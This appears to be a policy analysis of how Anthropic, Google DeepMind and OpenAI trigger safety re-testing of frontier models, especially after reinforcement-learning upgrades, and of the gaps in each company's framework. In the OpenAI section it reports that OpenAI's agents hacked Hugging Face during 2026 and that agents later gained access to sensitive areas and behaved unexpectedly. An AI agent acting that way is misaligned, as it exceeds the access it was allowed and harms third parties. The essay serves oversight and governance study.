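Progress at Anthropic has also accelerated since it chose the interval. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, reports that METR investigated the company's internal data in 2026. METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double the pace, six months allow as much progress as a year did before, or as much as about 8 to 18 months did across METR's range.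 A rule based on a fixed increase in capability would require tests more often as progress sped up, whereas a fixed interval allows more change between tests.

A calendar deadline has the advantage that anyone can tell when it has passed. Anthropic could report that it was three days late because the rule set a date. It has never had to report a similar overrun in effective compute, and an outsider would find one almost impossible to detect.

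### Version 3 and "significantly more capable"

Anthropic had begun to rely on broader comparisons of capability before it rewrote the policy. One threshold in version 2.2 was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Because of this difficulty, it had already promised, when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities", with no compute multiple or date attached. Such a report examines the danger that a model might pursue harmful goals of its own and what the company has done about it.

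Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later and applied a similar approach to the whole policy. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Version 3.4 specifies three areas for that earlier analysis: chemical and biological weapons, misalignment in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

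This trigger can detect gains from RL because it compares what models can do, however they learned it. It would also work for a case like GPT-5, where a more capable model probably used less training compute than its predecessor, and for a small model that learned from a stronger one's answers. It doesn't require a decision about whether to count the compute used by the teacher or the grader.

Version 3.4 sets no numerical threshold for "significantly". The jump from V3 to R1 would surely qualify, since accuracy on competition maths doubled. OpenAI said that o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks, and careful readers could disagree about whether that is significant or routine. The policy also does not name the tests to use, and R1's uneven gains showed that the choice of test could decide the answer.

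Under this rule, several modest RL updates can add up to a significant change if there is no analysis in between, because Anthropic compares each release with the models it has already analysed. But a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a new model, also counts as a public analysis. If Anthropic publishes a brief one with each update, the baseline moves up every time, and the updates might never add up to a significant change.

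For models that Anthropic uses only internally, the trigger depends on risk. Once Anthropic determines that such a model could pose misalignment or automated-research risks well beyond those it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. This is a useful addition because a developer can use a new model internally for months before releasing it. However, the 30 days start when Anthropic decides that the model qualifies, and it has no deadline for making that decision.

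The regular reports are a backstop, but they can take longer to cover a new model than the three-to-six-month schedule suggests. Since version 3.4, a Risk Report need only describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If a model is released the day after that date and is not judged significantly more capable, almost seven months could pass before a Risk Report covers it. Anthropic might publish a system card for the model in the meantime, but it says it holds Risk Reports to a higher standard of thoroughness.

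Version 3 does improve on the older rule in one way, because readers can at least look for the argument that one model's assessment covers another. Under version 2.2, Anthropic did not have to explain publicly why an earlier assessment still applied to a model that met neither condition. Under version 3, a Risk Report must give capability evaluations for every model it covers, and Anthropic may analyse similar models together only if it justifies the grouping. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concentrates on Mythos 5 and a model called only "Model 2", and has a separate section on the rest.

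### When informed judges disagree

The automated-research section of that report was an early test of how well judgement works. Anthropic's threshold there is, in part, that AI's contribution to research doubles the pace of AI progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

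This threshold triggers stronger safeguards rather than re-testing, but both depend on the same kind of judgement. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive internal data, so a lack of access cannot fully explain the disagreement. Its review also appeared 113 days after 15 July, long enough for task horizons to more than double at METR's fastest estimate of the trend.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to measure. He accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He promised a report on where the company stood against its own policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown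 Calls* (2026) carries his statement in full.

Anthropic changed its public position within days. An amended prospectus for its planned public share sale had said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it filed another amendment stating that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction.

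UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says Anthropic also acknowledged in the prospectus that it had not always recognised significant acceleration promptly and might fail to do so again. This admission is more troubling, because a rule that starts when the company "determines" something can't start until the company notices it.

### Criticism of version 3

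Most outside criticism of the rewrite concerns a different change. Version 2.2 committed Anthropic to restricting deployment and further training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3 drops that unconditional promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz credits the company with announcing the change openly but argues that it broke promises people had relied on. He expects this to make future trust and coordination harder, both with Anthropic and between laboratories and governments.

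Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change and was not at Anthropic when it made the earlier commitments, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and ambitious goals work better. Anthropic explains the rewrite as a response to a collective-action problem. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

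This argument supports dropping a promise to stop, but not removing the number from the re-testing rule. Testing a model after a fixed gain in performance takes time and staff, but it does not require a developer to let competitors overtake it. Anthropic gave a stronger reason in 2024 for removing the number, which was that nobody could measure the quantity well enough. Dropping the promise also reduces the effect that prompt re-testing can have on what happens next. Under version 2.2, a re-test could oblige Anthropic to upgrade its safeguards or stop. Under version 3, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide what to do by weighing the risks against the benefits.

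Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, raised the treatment of internal models in October 2026. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Calvin objected to version 3 and to a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he said had no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered at length with examples of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying Mythos and supporting SB 53, a Californian AI safety law. These examples are relevant to whether Anthropic deserves trust, but outsiders can't use them to check when an internal RL upgrade should trigger a new analysis.

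Version 3.4, from July 2026, is the latest that Anthropic is known to have published, and the company's prospectus said it was considering another update. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He had recommended 60 to 90 days and said the company might lengthen the wait over time. A minimum delay has the opposite effect to a re-testing interval, because the same 14 days hold back more progress when progress speeds up. But Anthropic would still have to decide whether a large RL upgrade to an existing model counts as a new frontier model.

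## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework: from fine-tuning progress to capability checks

Google DeepMind published numerical triggers for re-testing in May 2024 and dropped them less than nine months later, a year before Anthropic gave up its compute multiple. Since April 2026, it has checked models for a "material" change in capability when a post-training run ends. This rule suits RL much better than the old triggers did, but the company decides for itself how large a change is material.

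### Six times the compute, three months of fine-tuning

Google DeepMind's framework is built on capability thresholds that the company calls Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Version 1.0 had seven, in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. The company planned "early warning evaluations" to detect when a model was getting close to one. It was "aiming" to run them for every sixfold increase in effective compute and "for every 3 months of fine-tuning progress", but did not commit to this schedule. It hoped to have the framework in place by early 2025.

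A footnote equates a sixfold rise in effective compute with a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large. This fits pretraining, where compute grows with the square of model size if a developer enlarges the model and its data in the same proportion, and the square root of 6 is 2.45. An RL run doesn't change the model's size. The company defined effective compute as a measure of performance, so a developer could in principle measure it after RL. But the sixfold rule would then cover fine-tuning gains too, which would leave little need for a separate three-month clause. The company therefore probably expected that effective compute would not reflect at least some of those gains.

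Version 1.0 does not define "fine-tuning progress", so three months of it could mean three calendar months, the work the developer normally does in that time, or the capability its models normally gain in that time. These are roughly the same while work continues at a steady pace, but they differ when an RL programme speeds up.

Suppose a developer finishes a full round of tests on 1 January. Until then, its post-training used 100,000 GPU-hours a month and produced gains equivalent to a 1.32-fold increase in compute every three months, in line with Anthropic's informal estimate. In January it raises RL to 600,000 GPU-hours a month, and the gains rise to the equivalent of a 1.5-fold increase in compute every month.

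| Meaning of "3 months of fine-tuning progress" | Next round due when | Date | Gain since the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three months have passed | 1 April | 3.4-fold |
| Work done | Post-training has used 300,000 GPU-hours | Mid-January | 1.2-fold |
| Capability gained | Gains are worth a 1.32-fold rise in compute | About 21 January | 1.3-fold |

If the same speed-up came from a better algorithm, with GPU-hours unchanged, measuring progress by the work done would also put the next round on 1 April. Only a measure of capability responds to both kinds of speed-up. Elapsed time is perhaps the most natural reading, but it makes the word "progress" redundant. The example is plausible, since RL compute for early reasoning models was growing about tenfold every three to five months.

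### What the safety buffer had to cover

When Google DeepMind (2024) announced the framework, it promised to test models often enough to have warning before one reached a threshold, called a critical capability level (CCL). According to a footnote in version 1.0, that warning should come before the model is "6x in effective compute or 3 months of fine-tuning away from the CCL".

Requiring a new test when either condition is met leaves a gap, because a model can gain from pretraining compute and fine-tuning at once. Suppose a model needs a sevenfold increase in compute to reach a CCL. It is outside the sixfold margin and, at the old pace of fine-tuning, about 21 months away, so it is not flagged. Its successor has 5.5 times the compute from pretraining and just under three months of ordinary fine-tuning, which is worth another 1.3-fold. Multiplied together, these give a 7.15-fold increase,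 enough to cross the CCL before either condition triggers a new test.

The buffer therefore has to cover the largest combined gain possible between two rounds of testing. At the ordinary pace, that gain is 6 × 1.32, or about 7.9-fold. Anthropic's first policy left some room for post-training by pairing a fourfold interval with a sixfold buffer. Google DeepMind left no room because it set both the interval and the buffer at sixfold.

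With the faster RL programme, the combined gain could be as much as 6 × 3.4, or about 20-fold. Looked at another way, three months of RL would use up so much of the sixfold margin that a 1.8-fold rise in pretraining compute would exhaust the rest. If nobody measured the RL gain, the developer would not know that the buffer had gone until the next round of tests. (The arithmetic assumes that the two kinds of gain multiply, which is a simplification.)

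Under another footnote in Version 1.0, a model's capabilities include those that would result from "any reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding." This helps with familiar kinds of RL, but not with a training method the testers did not foresee.

### How the numbers disappeared

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) came out on 4 February, about when the company had hoped to finish implementing the first version and two weeks after DeepSeek released R1. It dropped the sixfold and three-month figures, and its section on evaluations gives no reason. The company now intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show "an exceptional increase in capabilities over previous models". It kept the safety buffer and said it might test more often or change the alert threshold if progress made the buffer inadequate.

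Without a set testing interval, outsiders could no longer tell whether a test was late, and they also had trouble finding out what the company had tested. In late March 2025, Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke public commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. The model had reached the alarm level for cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*, published that August.

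The same article describes a case where the new trigger worked. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, and Google used new RL methods to teach it to do so productively. Google fully reviewed the model under the framework because of "exceptional differences" from earlier models, and found that it might have reached the alarm level for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. If Deep Think shared its base model with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a trigger based on pretraining compute would not have prompted that review.

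A series of ordinary RL upgrades might never count as "exceptional". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0*, published in September 2025, set a lower threshold. The company would assess every new frontier model before its first external release, and later versions if they had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". It would check for such changes with general capability tests, run for example after a pretraining or post-training run.

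Google DeepMind still tests partly on a schedule. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says that the company tests at "a fixed cadence" and whenever it detects a significant jump in capability. According to the card, the buffer lets the company assume that if a model does not reach the alarm level, models developed before the next regular round will not reach the CCL. The card does not give the interval between rounds, so readers cannot judge whether that assumption is safe.

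### The material capability change assessment

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) describes a two-stage process for re-testing models. When a post-training run ends, staff first carry out a "material capability change assessment" on various checkpoints (saved copies of the model) to determine whether the new version needs another full "critical capability assessment". They consider each checkpoint's provenance, size, modality (the kinds of input and output it handles) and general benchmark scores, and compare it with the last checkpoint that had a full assessment. They may also run light versions of the early warning tests.

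This solves two problems with compute triggers. First, the end of an RL run now prompts a check, however few operations the run took. Second, small upgrades count cumulatively because the comparison is always with the last fully assessed checkpoint. Under Anthropic's current policy, by contrast, a brief system card can move the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum also points out that capability thresholds can be linked more directly to risk than compute thresholds.

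However, three of the four factors may barely change in an RL upgrade. R1 had the same base model, size and text-only format as V3. Provenance might include a new RL run or a stronger teacher's outputs, but it would not show how much the model had gained from them. The decision would therefore depend mainly on the benchmarks, where R1's gains over V3 ranged from slight to very large. The framework does not specify the benchmarks or how many points are "material".

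Version 3.1 also narrowed the condition for a full assessment. Under version 3.0, a material increase in performance was enough, and the company explained that such a change might undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. Version 3.1 turns that explanation into a second requirement, so the company must also believe that the improvement could materially undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. One example in the glossary is a model reaching a CCL that its previous version had not reached, which is something a full assessment is supposed to determine.

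Google DeepMind treats versions as the same model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same "foundational training run". Every new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first general release. A reasoning model made by applying RL to an existing base would probably count as a new version instead, so it would get a full assessment only if it met both requirements. The rule applies to external releases, so it does not clearly require a full assessment of an RL upgrade that Google uses only internally.

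### The assessment in use

Google DeepMind fully evaluated Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, although it was based on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. The model reached the alarm level for cyberattacks, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but not the CCL. It was below the alarm level in every other area.

The next two releases relied on that result. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (May 2026) says that the model "excels at agents and coding" but has no meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance relevant to frontier safety compared with 3.1 Pro. The company was therefore confident that 3.5 Flash was unlikely to reach any CCL. It ran extra tests only for cyberattacks, where the alert threshold had already been reached.

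The company used almost the same words in July in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), which includes these scores:

| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, coding tasks | 54.2% | 58.7% |
| DeepSWE, long software engineering tasks | 12% | 49% |
| MLE-Bench, machine learning engineering | 42.6% | 63.9% |
| GDPVal-AA, knowledge work (rating) | 965 | 1,421 |

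Machine learning research is one of the framework's areas of risk, and it is hard to describe a score on machine learning engineering that rises by half as no material increase. Google DeepMind could have argued more plausibly that the model was still far from the CCL, which requires AI progress to accelerate substantially. Instead, it denied that there had been a material increase and did not publish the results of the assessment behind that judgement. For more detail, the card refers readers to the 3.1 Pro card, which refers them to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, about a model from the previous November.

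A full assessment followed in August. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) describes a model based on 3.6 Flash, with algorithmic improvements to its reasoning, that scored 65.3% on DeepSWE. The model was below the alarm level for machine learning research, which suggests that the July decision was safe in that area. In the CBRN tests, however, some expert testers obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios they tried, and the company judged that the model had reached the alarm level, though not the CCL.

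Gemini 3.1 Pro was below that alarm level in February. Either the series crossed it with the last upgrade, or 3.5 or 3.6 Flash had already crossed it when the company cleared them by comparison. The published results don't show which. The buffer worked in one sense, because a model reached the alarm level before any was found to have reached the CCL. But the cards show about six months between full assessments, and a three-month calendar rule would have required one around May, when 3.5 Flash came out.

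The alarm level can also change. Deep Think may have reached the CBRN alarm level in August 2025, but 3.1 Pro, tested in its own Deep Think mode, was below it six months later. Google DeepMind had rewritten the CBRN threshold in between, so the two results are not directly comparable. Version 3.1 of the framework also allows the company to update an alarm level after a model reaches it, if the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL.

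Gemini 3.8 Flash appeared in September, three weeks after 3.7 Flash. Android Authority counted it as Google's third Flash release in six weeks. A rule requiring tests only every three months could have allowed all three releases without a test, whereas Google DeepMind fully assessed one of them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) again reports no material increase in the framework's areas of risk and relies on the results for 3.7 Flash. Yet in its *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash*, Google Cloud promises customers "substantial gains from 3.7 Flash", including in software engineering and multi-step reasoning in specialised fields.

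Both statements could be true if the gains have little to do with weapons or cyberattacks. But the usual buffer inference applies only to a model that has not reached the alarm level, and 3.7 Flash had reached two alarm levels, so the case for 3.8 Flash depended on the claim that it had not materially improved in those areas. The 3.8 Flash card reports no additional cyber tests, unlike the cards for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash.

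### Who checks the judgement

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a team member at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomes the clearer account of how the company reassesses new versions. The reviewer mainly objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. It does not say when outside experts must be involved, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree. These omissions matter more now that the trigger has no numerical threshold. Two competent teams could look at the 3.6 Flash scores and disagree about whether the change was material, and the framework gives no way to settle the disagreement.

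Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced at the end of September, came with a 217-page safety report. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the report's length but complained that Google compared Argon with either 3.8 Flash or 3.1 Pro, whichever made Argon look better. His complaint was mainly about measures of good behaviour, such as whether a model flatters its users. A re-testing rule based on comparing models could have the same problem unless it fixes the baseline, as version 3.1 of the framework does.

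Google followed Argon two weeks later with Gemini 4 Carbon, which it said built on Argon, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity*. If the two share a foundational training run, Carbon counts as a version of Argon and does not automatically need a full assessment before general release. Google first gave Carbon only to selected cybersecurity companies, and version 3.1 of the framework also lets it skip a full assessment for small, low-risk releases like this one.

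## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: from doubling compute to testing each release

OpenAI's original trigger for re-testing was a doubling of effective compute, the lowest threshold among the three companies. OpenAI dropped it in April 2025, two months after Google DeepMind dropped its sixfold rule, and tied testing mainly to releases. In 2026, after its AI agents hacked another company, OpenAI also began deciding whether individual RL runs could go ahead.

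### What the doubling rule covered

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four kinds of catastrophic risk: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. Staff rated each model low, medium, high or critical for each risk, both with and without safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its ratings with safeguards were all medium or below, and develop it further only if they were all high or below.

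OpenAI promised to run its tests "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change" before, during and after training, including at any ">2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". Doubling compute was therefore only one of the occasions for testing. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's shorter public summary, which promised evaluations "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise describes the rule as testing at least every time effective training compute doubles.

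The breakthrough condition matters more for RL. Teaching a model to reason at length through large-scale RL was surely a major algorithmic breakthrough, so o1 would have met the condition regardless of its compute. It is less clear that o3 would have. OpenAI gave it ten times as much RL as o1 and taught it to use tools, but one could call that more of the same method.

The beta did not define effective compute or name the model from which to count the doubling. It also did not explain whether RL applied after pretraining belonged to the same training run, and the answer makes an enormous difference. OpenAI's chart of o1's progress covers roughly a thousandfold increase in RL compute, which is about ten doublings. If the RL stage was a run of its own, OpenAI owed about ten rounds of tests over that stretch. If it was a continuation of pretraining, the total probably rose by only a few per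 cent and OpenAI owed none. (Both counts use raw FLOP. A count based on task performance would depend on the tests.)

OpenAI was more thorough about fine-tuning. Staff were to test both base models and versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, with no safeguards, to find the "worst known case". Such fine-tuning can reveal some of the capabilities that a later RL run would bring out. OpenAI also planned to test checkpoints periodically during training. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, staff discover a much better prompting technique and therefore forecast a critical cyber rating within six months. OpenAI thus recognised in 2023 that capability could rise without more training compute, although it did not quantify such gains.

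### o1 and the release rule

OpenAI (2024) published a system card for o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024, the day it released them. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that reviews test results, rated both models medium risk overall: medium for CBRN and persuasion, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy. The ratings were the same with and without safeguards.

OpenAI rated the models medium for CBRN because they could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It judged that they could not enable non-experts to create one, since that takes hands-on laboratory skills. The beta framework allowed the release only of models rated medium or lower.

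According to the system card, OpenAI ran evaluations throughout training and development, with a final round before launch. OpenAI could not release a model without a risk rating, so it had to test o1 whether or not the model's effective compute had doubled. Raw compute had probably not come close to doubling, since Epoch AI estimates o1's total at less than 1.1 times GPT-4o's. A rule based on raw compute would therefore not have required these tests.

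Pre-release test results can depend on which version of a model is tested. OpenAI gave a near-final version of o1-preview hacking challenges, with 12 attempts at each. It solved 26.7% of the high-school-level challenges and 2.5% of the professional ones, while the final version solved 43.0% and 7.3%. The difference did not affect the rating, because a version without safety training had already scored about as well as the final model and still fell short of a medium risk rating. But if OpenAI had tested only the near-final version, it would have badly underestimated the hacking ability of the model it released days later.

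### What a release gate leaves out

A release gate requires a developer to test a model before launching it, but doesn't cover a model that stays inside the company. Such a model can still cause harm. Employees may use it to write code or run experiments, someone may steal it, and an agent in training may do damage through its tools.

OpenAI can have a model for months before releasing it. It had announced o3 by January 2025 but did not release it until 16 April. If testing before release had been the only rule, OpenAI could have used the model internally for those three months without a full assessment. The beta framework had other rules, including the checkpoint tests and the limit on developing models rated critical, but outsiders could see only the results OpenAI chose to publish, usually with a launch.

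Testing at release also puts testers under time pressure. METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August and a later one on 3 September, and finished testing on 9 September, three days before release. In METR's autonomy tests, the models did no better than the best public model. However, METR could not confidently set an upper limit on their abilities, because a little work on the agent software raised performance substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. It thought a small amount of fine-tuning could also improve performance further. Under a compute or calendar rule, testers could have started on an earlier checkpoint, with no launch date to meet.

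### The April 2025 rewrite

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the beta on 15 April 2025, the day before o3 came out. It sets no compute multiple for re-testing models, and none of the 12 key changes in its change log mentions dropping the beta's doubling rule.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI explained that it wanted a different approach to testing because advances in reasoning let it improve models more often and "sometimes without major new training runs". The framework itself similarly says that these advances can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. OpenAI concluded that it needed tests it could repeat quickly. It now runs automated "scalable evaluations" on every covered model before deployment. Each evaluation has a score, set in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. If the Safety Advisory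 Group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as work with outside experts or a laboratory study.

The new rule applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing safeguards report does not address. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release, such as o1 or o3;
- any agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier, including significant agents used only inside the company;
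- any significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply;
- incremental updates or distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI will also select a checkpoint to assess during development. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

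| Kind of change | 2023 beta | April 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| New frontier model for release | Risk rating needed before release | Automated tests before release |
| Training checkpoint | Periodic tests, including after a doubling of effective compute | Assessment if forecasts suggest severe risk during development |
| New training method | Tests after a "major algorithmic breakthrough" | No separate trigger |
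| Incremental update | Tests if the capability change is "non-trivial" | Covered if the increase is "unexpectedly significant" |
| Distilled model | No separate rule | Same as an incremental update |
| Agent used only inside OpenAI | No separate rule | Covered if it substantially advances the frontier |

The rule on internal agents is a clear improvement because it applies regardless of how much compute the agent needed. The rule on updates is weaker than the one it replaced. Read literally, it covers only gains that OpenAI did not expect, so it would not apply if an RL run intended to make a model much better at coding succeeded. The general rule could still cover that update, but only if someone judged that the update could plausibly reach a threshold.

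A footnote on derived models has a related problem. If OpenAI has found that a model does not reach the High threshold, versions it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from that model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, "barring reason to believe a significant increase in capability has occurred". This is sensible for distillation and compression, which usually produce a weaker model, but much less so for RL fine-tuning, which developers use to make a model stronger. V3 and R1 show how large the difference can be. The footnote's exception would cover a case like that, but someone would first have to measure the increase.

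The rewrite also narrowed OpenAI's promise to fine-tune models for testing. OpenAI now aims to approximate what attackers could get out of a model with the access they would have. It gives fine-tuning as an example for models whose parameters it will publish. For a model available only through OpenAI's service, staff would test a version that rarely refuses, using the strongest settings and the best available agent software. This is a reasonable way to estimate what outsiders can do today, but it gives less warning of what OpenAI's next RL run might add.

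### Arguments over the loss of the number

The argument for re-testing after small increases in compute predates reasoning models. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites research in which in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. Some other ability might therefore change a model's risks within a threefold increase, before Anthropic's fourfold trigger required a new test. The paper calls OpenAI's twofold rule wiser, provided the company can stick to it.

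That argument supports frequent testing, which a release gate can provide. By April 2025, OpenAI had published Preparedness findings for GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5, six releases in under a year. Suppose pretraining compute was growing fourfold a year and post-training added another threefold, as Anthropic had informally estimated. If the two multiply, effective compute grew twelvefold a year, which is about 3.6 doublings, or one every three to four months. On these assumptions, testing each release produced more rounds of tests than a doubling rule would have, even one that measured post-training gains correctly. It also required no estimate of effective compute, and it would have covered GPT-5, which probably used less compute than its predecessor.

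The doubling rule's one advantage was that an overdue test would have broken OpenAI's commitment, but outsiders could not have shown that a test was overdue because OpenAI never defined effective compute. The greater loss was the general duty to test during training whenever capability changed by a non-trivial amount. The checkpoint rule that replaced it depends on OpenAI's forecasts.

One of the main complaints in the critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is that the new version hardly mentions forecasting capabilities, whereas the beta envisaged predicting when a model would reach a threshold and preparing safeguards in time. The review does not discuss the doubling rule itself. The reviewer also objects to the lack of a safety buffer. OpenAI accepts that any single round of tests gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, but the reviewer argues that the purpose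 of testing is to establish an upper bound, which requires a margin for better elicitation.

A company that tests every release still needs a buffer for two kinds of progress. After release, users can find better prompts and agent software for a model that OpenAI has already cleared. Inside the company, RL can keep improving a model between assessments. The reviewer argues that, if OpenAI is not willing to delay a launch, it would do better to test less hurriedly and keep a buffer than to rush to finish every evaluation before release. METR had six days with the later o1-preview, which supports that view.

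The same review praises the wide scope of testing, especially that it includes internal agents. It also claims that OpenAI had ignored its earlier promise to test fine-tuned versions. That claim may be too sweeping, since the o1 system card lists "custom model training" among the methods that testers used where relevant.

Neither version gives anyone outside OpenAI the power to require a test. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decisions and can act without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. In the beta, OpenAI promised independent audits of its evaluations, but the 2025 version calls for third-party tests only when OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants them.

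### 2026: decisions about individual RL runs

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. In response, the company paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, according to its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). It also put its largest planned frontier RL run on hold while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale. That run was still on hold when the post appeared.

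OpenAI made these pauses because of an incident and because a test result suggested that a model was more dangerous than expected. Neither a compute ratio nor a release date triggered them. Size still influenced which run OpenAI held back the longest, but the company published no FLOP figure for that run and no rule for how large a run must be to need special treatment.

OpenAI said it regarded frontier RL runs and internal use of frontier models as its highest-risk work, because both can combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. Re-testing covers the model that comes out of a run, but a review of the run itself also has to consider what the model might do during training. Unlike in pretraining, where a model only predicts text, an agent in RL may be executing code.

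The 2025 framework only partly covered this situation. It required OpenAI to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. In its August post, OpenAI described stricter controls and promised to "evolve" the framework, a plan that Constantin (2026) also reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model. But the April 2025 text is still the latest version of the framework that OpenAI is known to have published.

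OpenAI proposed a more general rule for RL runs on 28 September. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use such cases. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. It said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

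Several senior managers, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Managers responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group could only make recommendations. According to the same report, OpenAI had just paused training of its latest models again, after further reports of agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly.

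Reviewing each RL run avoids the main weakness of compute triggers, because the review doesn't depend on how much compute RL uses relative to pretraining. A run that added 1% to the total would need a safety case if OpenAI considered it a frontier run. How well this works will depend on how OpenAI interprets "frontier" and "continuing". An RL run that uses little compute could still produce a large jump in an older base model's capabilities. IT之家 took "continuing" to mean that developers submit the documents before a run begins. If a run lasts for months, a case written at the start will describe a much weaker model than the one in training at the end. OpenAI would then need a rule for renewing the case, and would again have to choose an interval of compute, time or capability.

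The September guidelines covered only the RL stage, not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a wider process with three stages. Staff first train and test a model in isolated research environments, then employees use it for practical work, and finally outsiders get access. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also said it had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model needed more time to meet OpenAI's safety standards.

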